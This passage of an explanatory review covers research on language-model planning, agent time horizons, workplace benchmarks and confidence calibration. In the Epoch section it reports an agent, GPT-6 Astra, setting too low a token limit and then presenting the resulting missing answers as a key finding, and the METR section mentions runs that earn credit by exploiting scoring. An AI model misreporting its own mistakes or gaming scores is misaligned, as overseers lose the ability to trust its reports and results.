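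The third finding depended partly on how researchers asked the model to check its plans. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) gave the model the definition of every action and told it to verify the preconditions at each step and write down the new state. If it found an error, it tried again with its earlier plans and criticisms in the prompt. Without outside feedback, this raised Gemini 1.5 Pro from 49.8% to 89.3% on the three-to-five-block problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68% to 89.5%. Taking the majority verdict of five separate checks worked almost as well as using a perfect checker. Gemma-2 27B, a smaller model, did not improve on Blocksworld, and Gemini reached only 32.8% on large logistics problems.

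Kambhampati and colleagues also argued that a system that takes the same time to produce every token can't be doing principled reasoning, since some questions need much more work than others. Like the depth limit on a single pass, this doesn't apply to a reasoning model, which can write more tokens for harder questions. On Mystery Blocksworld, o1-preview wrote more when the shortest plan was longer. The original measurements were good evidence about the models of 2023 and early 2024, but they did not establish a limit on language models in general.

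### Language models against classical planners

A five-block problem is small for a classical planner. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, so that no model could have seen the exact tasks in training. The models received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. They had one attempt per task and could not run code. VAL, a program that replays plans, checked every answer. The researchers have since extended the study to 2026 models.

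The comparison included three classical planners, each with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. Scorpion Maidu, which won the competition's satisficing track, solved the most tasks. The table also shows the result of picking the best of the three in each domain.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Best planner per domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, obfuscated | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated |
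|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 23 | 31 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (painting patterns) | 21 | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (running an elevator) | 45 | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 34 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 30 | 38 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
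| Transport (delivering parcels) | 33 | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Total of 360 | 234 | 253 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than the best single planner. It was ahead by a total of 45 tasks across four domains and behind by 34 across the other four, with its largest deficit in Rovers, so another domain like Rovers could have reversed the result. The study therefore supports the word "rival" in its title better than a claim that models now plan better than planners. The result is still a large improvement over earlier models, since GPT-3.5 had solved none of the 360 tasks and GPT-4.1 only 20.

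Some of the plans were very long. GPT-5 wrote a valid 1,729-step plan for the elevator domain. A model with 99% accuracy per step and no way to correct errors would succeed at a plan of that length about once in 35 million tries. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table first. This simple strategy gives the six-step plan for the three-block problem above, but it can waste many moves on larger problems. The study accepted any valid plan, but Corrêa and colleagues write that classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest one.

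Planners also need far fewer computing resources. They ran on a single processor core and typically solved a task within seconds. The open model DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 tasks, needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory to run.

### Disguised domains that the model recognised

Corrêa and colleagues obfuscated the tasks by replacing all names of actions, facts and objects with random strings. DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer obfuscated tasks than original ones and GPT-5 solved 26% fewer, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer. Gemini also wrote much more reasoning on the obfuscated tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens.

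Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often worked out which domain the random strings disguised. For example, it identified Sokoban from the grid and the way objects pushed each other. It consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, so knowledge from training may have helped it there. It never identified the other four domains, yet it lost only seven tasks in them, and its net loss in the four it recognised was also seven. Recognition therefore can't explain most of its success, unless the model recognised more domains than it mentioned in its written reasoning.

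Many models still plan less well when the terms in a problem are renamed. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed a growing share of the terms in Blocksworld problems while keeping the structure fixed. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40.0% with all of them replaced. The model never refused to answer, but it wrote more malformed actions and more actions whose preconditions were false.

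### The 8-puzzle

*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, November 2025) reached a much more negative conclusion. It tested four models on 50 random 8-puzzles, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a 3-by-3 grid with one empty space. No such puzzle needs more than 31 moves. GPT-5 solved 8% with a plain prompt, 22% with worked examples and 30% when the examples demonstrated a simple search. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle in total across the three conditions.

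The models could then make up to three more attempts, each starting from the last valid position. When Schepanowski and Ling also described the error and gave the length of the shortest solution, GPT-5's success rate rose to 68%. On the puzzles it solved, GPT-5 used an average of 24 minutes, 75,000 tokens and 49 moves, although 21 moves would have been enough.

In the last experiment, software listed the legal moves and asked for one move at a time. No model solved any puzzle, and GPT-5 returned to an earlier position in every trial, which ended the run. Schepanowski and Ling take this as evidence of weak planning even when models don't have to work out which moves are legal, but the 8-puzzle result is better evidence about planning without memory than about planning in general. Each prompt contained only the current board, the legal moves and the previous move, so the model had no record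 of earlier positions or of any plan it had started, and had to begin again on every move. In the million-step Tower of Hanoi experiment, a weaker model succeeded with similarly short prompts because they included the strategy.

The puzzle study's results differ from Corrêa and colleagues' partly because it predates Gemini 3.1 Pro. But GPT-5 was in both studies and solved 57% of the competition tasks, so the type of task must matter too. In Spanner and Childsnack, a model can find a short routine and repeat it for every nut or child. In the 8-puzzle, moving one tile into place often pushes another out of place, just as the block subgoals undid each other. GPT-5 solved only a third of the Sokoban tasks, which have similar interactions.

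### How next-token training can hide the plan

One proposed reason that models plan poorly is the way they learn to predict the next token. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) distinguish errors that build up while a model writes its answer from a failure to learn the right first step. During training, the model predicts each token of an answer from all the correct earlier tokens, which can make the later tokens so easy to predict that the model never learns to plan.

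The test uses a graph with several paths from one starting point. For example, the paths might be 7→3→9→4 and 7→1→8→2. The prompt lists the links in random order and asks for the path from 7 to 4. Once the training algorithm has supplied 7 and 3, the model can find 9 by looking up the link that starts at 3, and then find 4 in the same way. It needs to know the goal only to choose between 3 and 1, which requires tracing the path back from 4.

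The model quickly learns the easy steps, which then produce no more errors to learn from. That leaves one hard token, which the model gets right only if it has learned the whole backward trace, and it gets no credit for learning only part of it. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained small models on 200,000 graphs until they fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models chose the first step at random, so with five paths they were right about 20% of the time.

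Training the models to write the path backwards made the task easy, because only one link leads back from each point. This confirms that the models had the capacity to solve it. Hiding the correct earlier tokens during training, so that the model had to predict the whole path at once, also worked on some of the easier graphs.

Later training methods have done better. The model in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) also learns to predict its own next internal state, and it solved close to 100% of these graphs. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict several future tokens, which improved results on path-finding and logic problems. They proved for a simplified network that this training leads the model to work backwards from the goal. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann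 and colleagues (2026) report large gains on mazes and Sudoku from letting a model compute several steps internally before it outputs a token.

This explanation fits models that have to answer immediately, but it applies less clearly to reasoning models, which can write out the backward trace before giving the path. The graphs are also an extreme case, since only one token in each answer requires planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that the same problem arises in writing stories, because the author needs to settle the backstory before writing the conflict, but they did not test this.

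### Rhymes chosen before the line begins

Rhyming poetry can show whether ordinary language models look ahead, because choosing the rhyming word early makes it easier to end a line with a rhyme that makes sense. In 2025 Anthropic examined the internal activity of one of its Claude models as it completed a couplet. The first line was about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and Claude's second line ended in "starving rabbit". TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that words rhyming with "grab it" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had guessed that the model wrote word by word without much forethought.

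Finding the rhyme in a model's internal activity doesn't prove that the model uses it. The stricter test in *Where's the Plan?* (2026) is whether swapping in the activity from a couplet with a different rhyme changes the word the model writes. In a similar experiment in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), researchers suppressed the signals for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another. Larger models, with 8 to 14 billion weights, switched to the new rhyme. *What's the plan?* (2026) finds signs of such planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, including effects on the words that lead up to the rhyme.

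These experiments show that a model trained to predict the next token can prepare for later ones. But the model looks ahead only within one line of verse, where it just needs a suitable last word and a way to reach it. It doesn't have to track a changing state or check preconditions, so we can't infer from this how a model finds a plan of several hundred steps.

### Letting a verifier reject bad plans

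Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models could still be useful as part of a larger system, which they call LLM-Modulo. The model receives the problem and proposes a plan, which checking programs then test. If one finds an error, the system adds the error message to the prompt and the model proposes another plan. This repeats until a plan passes every check or the system runs out of attempts. For the couple's trip to the lakes, one program could add up the prices and another could look up the trains.

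*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) attributes the guarantee that accepted plans are correct entirely to the checkers. The guarantee covers only what they test, so a plan could pass both checkers and still include a closed hotel. The system finds a plan only if the model eventually proposes a valid one.

If each proposal had an independent 34% chance of being valid, a set of ten would include at least one valid plan 98% of the time. The measured gains are smaller, presumably because models tend to fail repeatedly on the same problems. Valmeekam and colleagues cite a system of this type that solved 82% of a subset of the Blocksworld problems and 70% of the logistics problems.

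### Letting a classical planner do the search

Another design uses the model to translate the request into PDDL, and a classical planner then searches for a solution. If the PDDL contains an error or the planner finds no solution, the system returns the error messages and the model revises its file. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery problem in which the model omitted the fact that two places are connected. The file was grammatically correct, but no truck could move. The planner's failure revealed the missing connection, and adding one line fixed the file.

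Jiang and colleagues used Llama 3.1-8B, a small model they had trained on such translations. With the planner Fast Downward, it solved 87.3% of the Mystery Blocksworld problems, while Claude 4.6, planning directly, solved 60.5%. Most of the improvement came from the training. Across the researchers' own benchmark, the planner could solve 9.7% of the grammatically correct files the model wrote before training and 80.1% of those it wrote afterward. The repair step raised this only to 80.7%.

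Stronger models may no longer benefit from using an external planner. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares models working alone with the same models writing and revising PDDL for a planner. The table shows success rates on four PlanBench domains.

| Domain | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini-3-flash alone | Gemini-3-flash with planner |
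|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Obfuscated logistics | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |

GPT-5.4's scores without the planner are surprisingly low, given that GPT-5-mini, a smaller and older model, averaged 76.6% alone on the same domains. GPT-5.4 may have run with little or no written reasoning. If so, the planner's advantage would be smaller with the model at full effort. A language model graded these plans, and repeated gradings of GPT-5.4's unaided answers differed by about seven points on average. The large gains in the table are much larger than that.

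On a hard set of Sokoban puzzles with long corridors, translating the puzzles into PDDL for a planner helped some models and hurt others. GPT-5-mini's score rose from about 13% to 34%, but Gemini-2.5-flash's fell from 78% to 20% and Gemini-3-flash's from 76% to 68%. Presumably the Gemini models made translation mistakes that they avoided when solving the puzzles directly. On scheduling meetings and trips, where the main difficulty is satisfying many constraints at once, the planner also brought no clear gain for either model in the table.

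As with the logic puzzles, if the model misreads a request, the planner solves the wrong problem. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models on translating goals that video-game testers had written informally. Each model was correct more than 92% of the time, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%.

### Letting the model guide the search

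A model can also help a planner search faster. Planners use a heuristic, a quick estimate of how far each state is from the goal, to decide which states to explore first. One classical heuristic, h_add, ignores the facts that actions delete and adds up the estimated number of actions needed to reach each part of the goal. In the three-block problem, putting B on C takes two actions. Putting A on B takes three, because the hand has to take C off A first. The estimate is five, one less than the true minimum, because it leaves out putting C down before picking up another block.

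Researchers give a language model the PDDL domain and ask it to write a heuristic as a computer program. They can test several candidates on practice problems and keep the one that helps most. A poor heuristic may slow the search, but it can't produce an invalid plan, because the planner still checks every precondition. Corrêa and colleagues have published work on this approach, using heuristics written in Python. La Malfa and colleagues describe a related method by Silver and colleagues, in which GPT-4 wrote a program to solve any problem in a domain and automatic tests helped it fix the errors.

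Even a flawed plan can be a useful starting point for a search. Valmeekam and colleagues gave plans written by language models to LPG, a planner that repairs a plan by removing its errors. LPG needed far fewer search steps on average when it started from these plans than when it started from an empty or random plan.

Classical heuristics already estimate plan length well, which limits what a language model can add. Debnath and colleagues tested how well different methods rank problems by the length of their shortest plans. The average rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect ordering, was 0.93 for the classical heuristic h_add and 0.83 for a language model that saw solved examples. They also studied systems that send easy problems to a language model and hard ones to a planner. Success there depended more on records of which problems that model had solved than on estimates of plan length,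 since changing the names in a problem can make a model fail without making the plan any longer.

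## Long tasks carried out by agents

Classical planning assumes that the description of the world is accurate and that actions work as specified. For example, a parcel is at the location listed in the task file, and a truck driven to Lyon always arrives. An agent booking a couple's trip to the lakes can't rely on these assumptions. It has to look up the fares, the booking site may fail, and the couple may change their minds after the agent has paid for the hotel.

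Suppose the agent has booked the hotel for €280 and tries to buy the train tickets for €190, but the booking tool returns "timed out". The payment may or may not have gone through. If the agent tries again and both payments succeed, the couple has spent €660 of a €600 budget. A careful agent first looks at the list of bookings and pays again only if the tickets aren't there. Recovery from error means noticing that an action didn't have its intended effect and getting back to a state from which the agent can still reach the goal.

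The couple then writes that they would rather leave a day later. Replanning means solving the planning problem again from the current state, with the current goal. The hotel booking is now part of the starting state, so the new plan has to move it, cancel it or work around it. An agent that ignored the booking could book a second hotel, and one that kept to the old plan would leave the couple with tickets for the wrong day.

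A program can simulate a formal plan before anyone acts on it, but an agent often learns that a precondition is false only when an action fails. Unlike moves in the Tower of Hanoi, some actions also can't be undone, such as buying a non-refundable ticket. The chance of repairing an error (c in the formula for long deductions) therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

### How METR measures a time horizon

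In March 2025, METR introduced the time horizon, which rates a model by how long people take to do the tasks it can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the later version of the method.

METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone needed while testing the task. The agent then attempts each task six times, within limits on time and tokens. Reviewers check for runs that earned credit by exploiting the scoring.

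METR then fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50% whatever the value of b, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to METR figures that tdo (2025) quoted in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform*. A curve through those two points gives a 26% chance of success on an eight-hour task. If GPT-5 made fatal errors at a constant rate, as the simple compounding argument assumes, the same 50% horizon would imply an 80% horizon of 44 minutes and a 9% chance of success at eight hours. GPT-5's success rate therefore starts to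 fall earlier than that argument predicts, then falls more slowly.

This is probably because tasks of the same length differ a lot in how hard they are for a model. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on each two-hour task.

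METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% gives a horizon of about half a minute. The exact number isn't reliable, but someone who needs an agent to be right nearly every time can't rely on the 50% horizon.

The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can run. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. Such tasks require replanning, so the time horizon is relevant to more than coding speed.

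### From one hour to 27

The best model's horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase per year. METR (2026) had earlier calculated a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, or less than fourfold per year. METR has found very similar trends at 50% and 80% success, so the 80% horizon has presumably grown about as fast while remaining several times shorter.

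METR needed harder tasks because the strongest models could already do nearly all of the old ones. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 set take people eight hours or more, and the human times for these long tasks are more often guesses. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours on that set are unreliable. For example, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

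The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the analysis treats the human times, and the doubling time changed by at most 10%. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the recorded times were all too long or all too short by the typical difference between people, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could bias the growth rate, but this has not been tested.

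Equal multiples of human time also don't always mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes the progress of earlier models look more impressive than it was, but it doesn't account for the recent growth, which was well above 30 minutes.

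A bigger limitation is the choice of tasks. Most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels, and found that agents do worse on messier tasks. The human times come from people new to the project, so someone familiar with the code might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

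### Customers and simulated workdays

tau-bench, the 2024 benchmark by Yao and colleagues that introduced pass^k, tests agents in customer service for a shop or an airline. The agent has a written policy, for example on which tickets qualify for a refund, and tools for reading and changing a database. A second language model plays a customer who, like most real customers, doesn't give clear instructions at the start. The customer reveals details gradually and may ask for something the policy forbids. At the end, software checks whether the database is in the correct state. GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks, and in the shop its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight tries at the same task, was below 25%.

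Tau-bench's 2025 successor, tau²-bench, added technical support for a phone company. The customer also has to act in these tasks, for example by switching on mobile data, so the agent must explain what to do and ask what happened. Models did markedly worse than when they controlled everything themselves. But by December 2025, OpenAI reported a score of 98.7% for GPT-5.2 on the phone-support tasks, which leaves little room to distinguish newer models on a single try. Errors in the answer keys are also a problem, and they left Rabanser and colleagues with only 26 usable tau-bench tasks.

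ORGWorld, a more recent test, simulates nine-hour workdays in which agents have to keep up with changing duties and follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, got through 69.6% of the days, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays*. Gemini 4 Carbon managed 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%. Claude's and Gemini's scores correspond to 39 and 31 days out of 56, so the gap between them could be partly luck, but both are too far ahead of most other models for luck to explain the difference.

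### Epoch's standard for employees

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tests models on the work of its own staff. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch tried six models in November 2026 and none met the standard it sets for employees. The two models in the title lead Epoch's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks, so a top position on the index did not mean that a model could do this work to Epoch's standard.

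In an earlier round of the trial, in October, models were given 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). They had to gather context and use tools as an employee would. Epoch scored the results against a rubric of the requirements it applies to human work, and a score of 100% would mean that it could hand the task over to a model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, 65%.

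Work that meets 65% of the requirements still fails, because Epoch would reject it or send it back for revision. The missing 35% may also be the hardest part. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments.

One failure happened during a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra evaluated other models:

1. It set a limit on how many tokens the tested models could use.
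2. The limit was too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer.
3. It presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities.

The second step gave the agent a reason to replan. It could have raised the limit and repeated a few of the failed runs to see whether answers appeared. Instead it kept to the original plan and reported its own mistake as a finding. All three steps could have passed a check that the code had run and that the report matched the data.

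The models did better on clearly defined work like coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. Claude Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one. But Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task from the trial because the same model usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models already do well keeps the average score down, and 11 tasks from one organisation are too few to estimate how much office work agents can do.

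Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work from a company that sells training data, includes a similar failure. A client named Anna moved out of her flat in August 2024 and wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent answered that either date would preserve a tax exclusion worth up to $250,000. Everything in the answer was correct, but the agent didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027. Anna needed that date in case the sale was delayed, and she couldn't have known to ask for it.

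### Do checkable tasks overstate the horizon?

The long horizons may mean that planning is largely solved where success can be checked, except at the horizon itself, where by definition half the attempts fail. The debugging tasks support this reading, since nobody can write a full plan for them in advance. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

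Naam (2026) takes the opposing view in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing from data OpenAI and Google published about their internal work that checkable tasks overstate what agents can do at work. For 80% success, Naam extrapolates METR's trend to a horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. He calculates that this is 133 times the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks and 177 times the horizon on Google's, which implies real horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

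Naam's ratios probably exaggerate the gap. The 26.7 hours is a conversion from Epoch's capability index, not a METR measurement, and METR measured a horizon of about that length two months later for only 50% success. If the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same as it was for GPT-5, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours has an 80% horizon of about five hours, roughly 25 times OpenAI's figure.

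At 50% success the gap looks smaller again. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how agents perform in the company's own research. The agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). This suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Some of the remaining difference may come from how the tasks were timed, if OpenAI's times are for employees who know the project and METR's are for outsiders. Some of the internal tasks may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses.

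The kind of task seems to affect agents' success at least as much as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. A single time horizon for "real work" would not show that difference.

Models are also improving at tasks that have no automatic check. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. But METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

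METR's own follow-up work provides the most direct evidence that checkable tasks overstate the horizon. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when scoring is automatic. Code can pass every test and still need more work before a project can use it. METR's figures are therefore good evidence that agents can plan and recover over many hours when tests show what is wrong, but much weaker evidence that they can do so in work like Epoch's pilot experiment, where the agent had to work out for itself that something had gone wrong.

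## Calibration: whether confidence matches accuracy

The agent in Epoch's pilot experiment reported its own mistake as a finding and gave no warning that it might be wrong. A low stated confidence would have given readers a reason to check, provided that the agent tended to be less confident when it was wrong.

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy at every confidence level, that is, if P(correct | confidence = c) = c for every c. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones, and a model can be good at either one and bad at the other.

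### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. Model A gives 60% confidence every time. Model B gives 95% confidence to its right answers and 90% to its wrong ones. A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 40 errors. B separates right from wrong perfectly, but its average confidence is 93%, far above its 60% accuracy.

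Model A is better for someone who takes the numbers at face value, for example to decide whether a 60% chance of being right is good enough to act on. Model B is better for someone who can check some of the answers. If they review every answer below 95%, they catch all 40 errors without reviewing any right answers. A developer with a sample of graded answers could also correct B's confidence by treating 95% as "right" and 90% as "wrong". This wouldn't work for A, because it gives every answer the same number.

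The most common single score for confidence is the Brier score, the average squared distance between the confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. Model A scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, and model B scores 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.3255. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes.

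Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. The evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence, such as 80% to 90%, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin b by its number of answers n_b:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

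The Brier score mixes calibration and discrimination, but a formula by the meteorologist Allan Murphy separates them again:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so a lower value is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between answers given at different confidence levels. Uncertainty is a × (1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy.

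| Measure | Model A (always 60%) | Model B (95% if right, 90% if wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0 | 0.33 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0 | 0.24 |
| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| ECE with ten equal bins | 0 points | 33 points |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

### How bins and questions distort the scores

With ten equal bins, all of model B's answers fall into the top one, where the average confidence is 93% and the accuracy is 60%, so the ECE is 33 points. With twenty bins, the answers given 90% and 95% confidence fall into separate bins and the ECE rises to 39 points, although the model hasn't changed. Errors within a bin can also cancel out. For example, a model might give half its answers 81% confidence and get them all right, and give the other half 89% confidence and get 70% of them right. In a bin from 80% to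 90%, the average confidence and the accuracy would both be 85%, although the confidence is off by 19 points in each half.

Narrower bins avoid this but contain fewer answers, so chance affects each bin's accuracy more. Among ten answers that a perfectly calibrated model gives at 70%, accuracy will differ from 70% by about 11 points on average. Every such gap adds to ECE, so a small test makes well-calibrated models look worse calibrated than they are. Chance has an even larger effect on maximum calibration error, which is the gap in the worst bin.

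The choice of questions can matter more than the choice of bins. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence on 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. It is perfectly calibrated on the full set, but if a benchmark keeps only the 100 questions it got wrong, its calibration error will be 90 percentage points. Mixing trivial questions with impossible ones can easily inflate AUROC, because the model then only has to tell the two types apart. The Brier score also depends on difficulty. A calibrated model that gives every question the same confidence gets a Brier score of 0.24 if it is right 60% of the time and 0.09 if it is right 90% of the time.

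### Ways to read a model's confidence

The most direct method uses the model's token probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter B serves as the confidence in option B. This requires no extra computation, but companies often withhold these probabilities for their commercial models, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench*. The method also works poorly for free text. A model that is sure of a bus time may divide the probability between "9.40" and "twenty to ten", so neither wording gets a high one. Reasoning models, by contrast, have usually stated the answer already in their written reasoning, so the final token is nearly certain even if the reasoning was wrong.

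Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage works with any model and takes only a few tokens. But the percentage is itself generated text, and *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that models have learned how people express confidence, not how often their own answers are right. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion weights give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked plainly, whether or not their answers are correct. Token probabilities separate right from wrong answers substantially better than these stated percentages do.

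Another method is to ask the same question several times and use the share of matching answers as the confidence. If seven of ten answers agree, the confidence is 70%. This method needs only the model's text output, but ten samples take ten times as much compute as one. The result also depends on the sampling temperature, because a lower setting makes the samples agree more often even if the most common answer is no more likely to be right. The method also can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. GPT-6.2 Astra gets nearly every prompt in *Humanity's First Exam* either always right or always wrong, so sampling would reveal its errors only where its wrong answers differ from one another.

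Semantic entropy refines this method by comparing meanings instead of wordings. Farquhar and colleagues described it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). The software samples several answers, and a language model groups those that mean the same. If p_c is the share of answers in group c, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_c × ln p_c

Suppose four of ten answers about the bus are "9.40", three are "twenty to ten", two are "10.10" and one is "8.40". Treating every wording as different gives an entropy of 1.28. Grouping the first two wordings, which give the same time, lowers it to 0.80. Ten matching answers would give zero. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without the grouping. It still misses errors that the model makes consistently, and Farquhar and colleagues present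 it only as a way to detect answers that vary arbitrarily.

The last method is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether its answer is right. This requires access to that activity and a set of graded answers, but the trained probe adds almost no computation per question. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes recovered well-calibrated information about accuracy from models whose stated confidence was too high. The direction in the network's activity that tracked accuracy was almost unrelated to the one that tracked stated confidence. Their cosine similarity was below 0.04, and two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be about as dissimilar. So at least some overconfident models contain better information about their accuracy than their stated confidence reflects.

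| Method | Access needed | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The model's probabilities | None | Depends on wording, and is near 100% after written reasoning |
| Stated percentage | Text only | A few tokens | Often close to 100% regardless of accuracy |
| Agreement among samples | Text only | Several full answers | Misses repeated errors |
| Semantic entropy | Text only | Several full answers and comparisons between them | Misses repeated errors, and may group answers wrongly |
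| Probe | Internal activity | Graded answers for training | May not transfer to new subjects |

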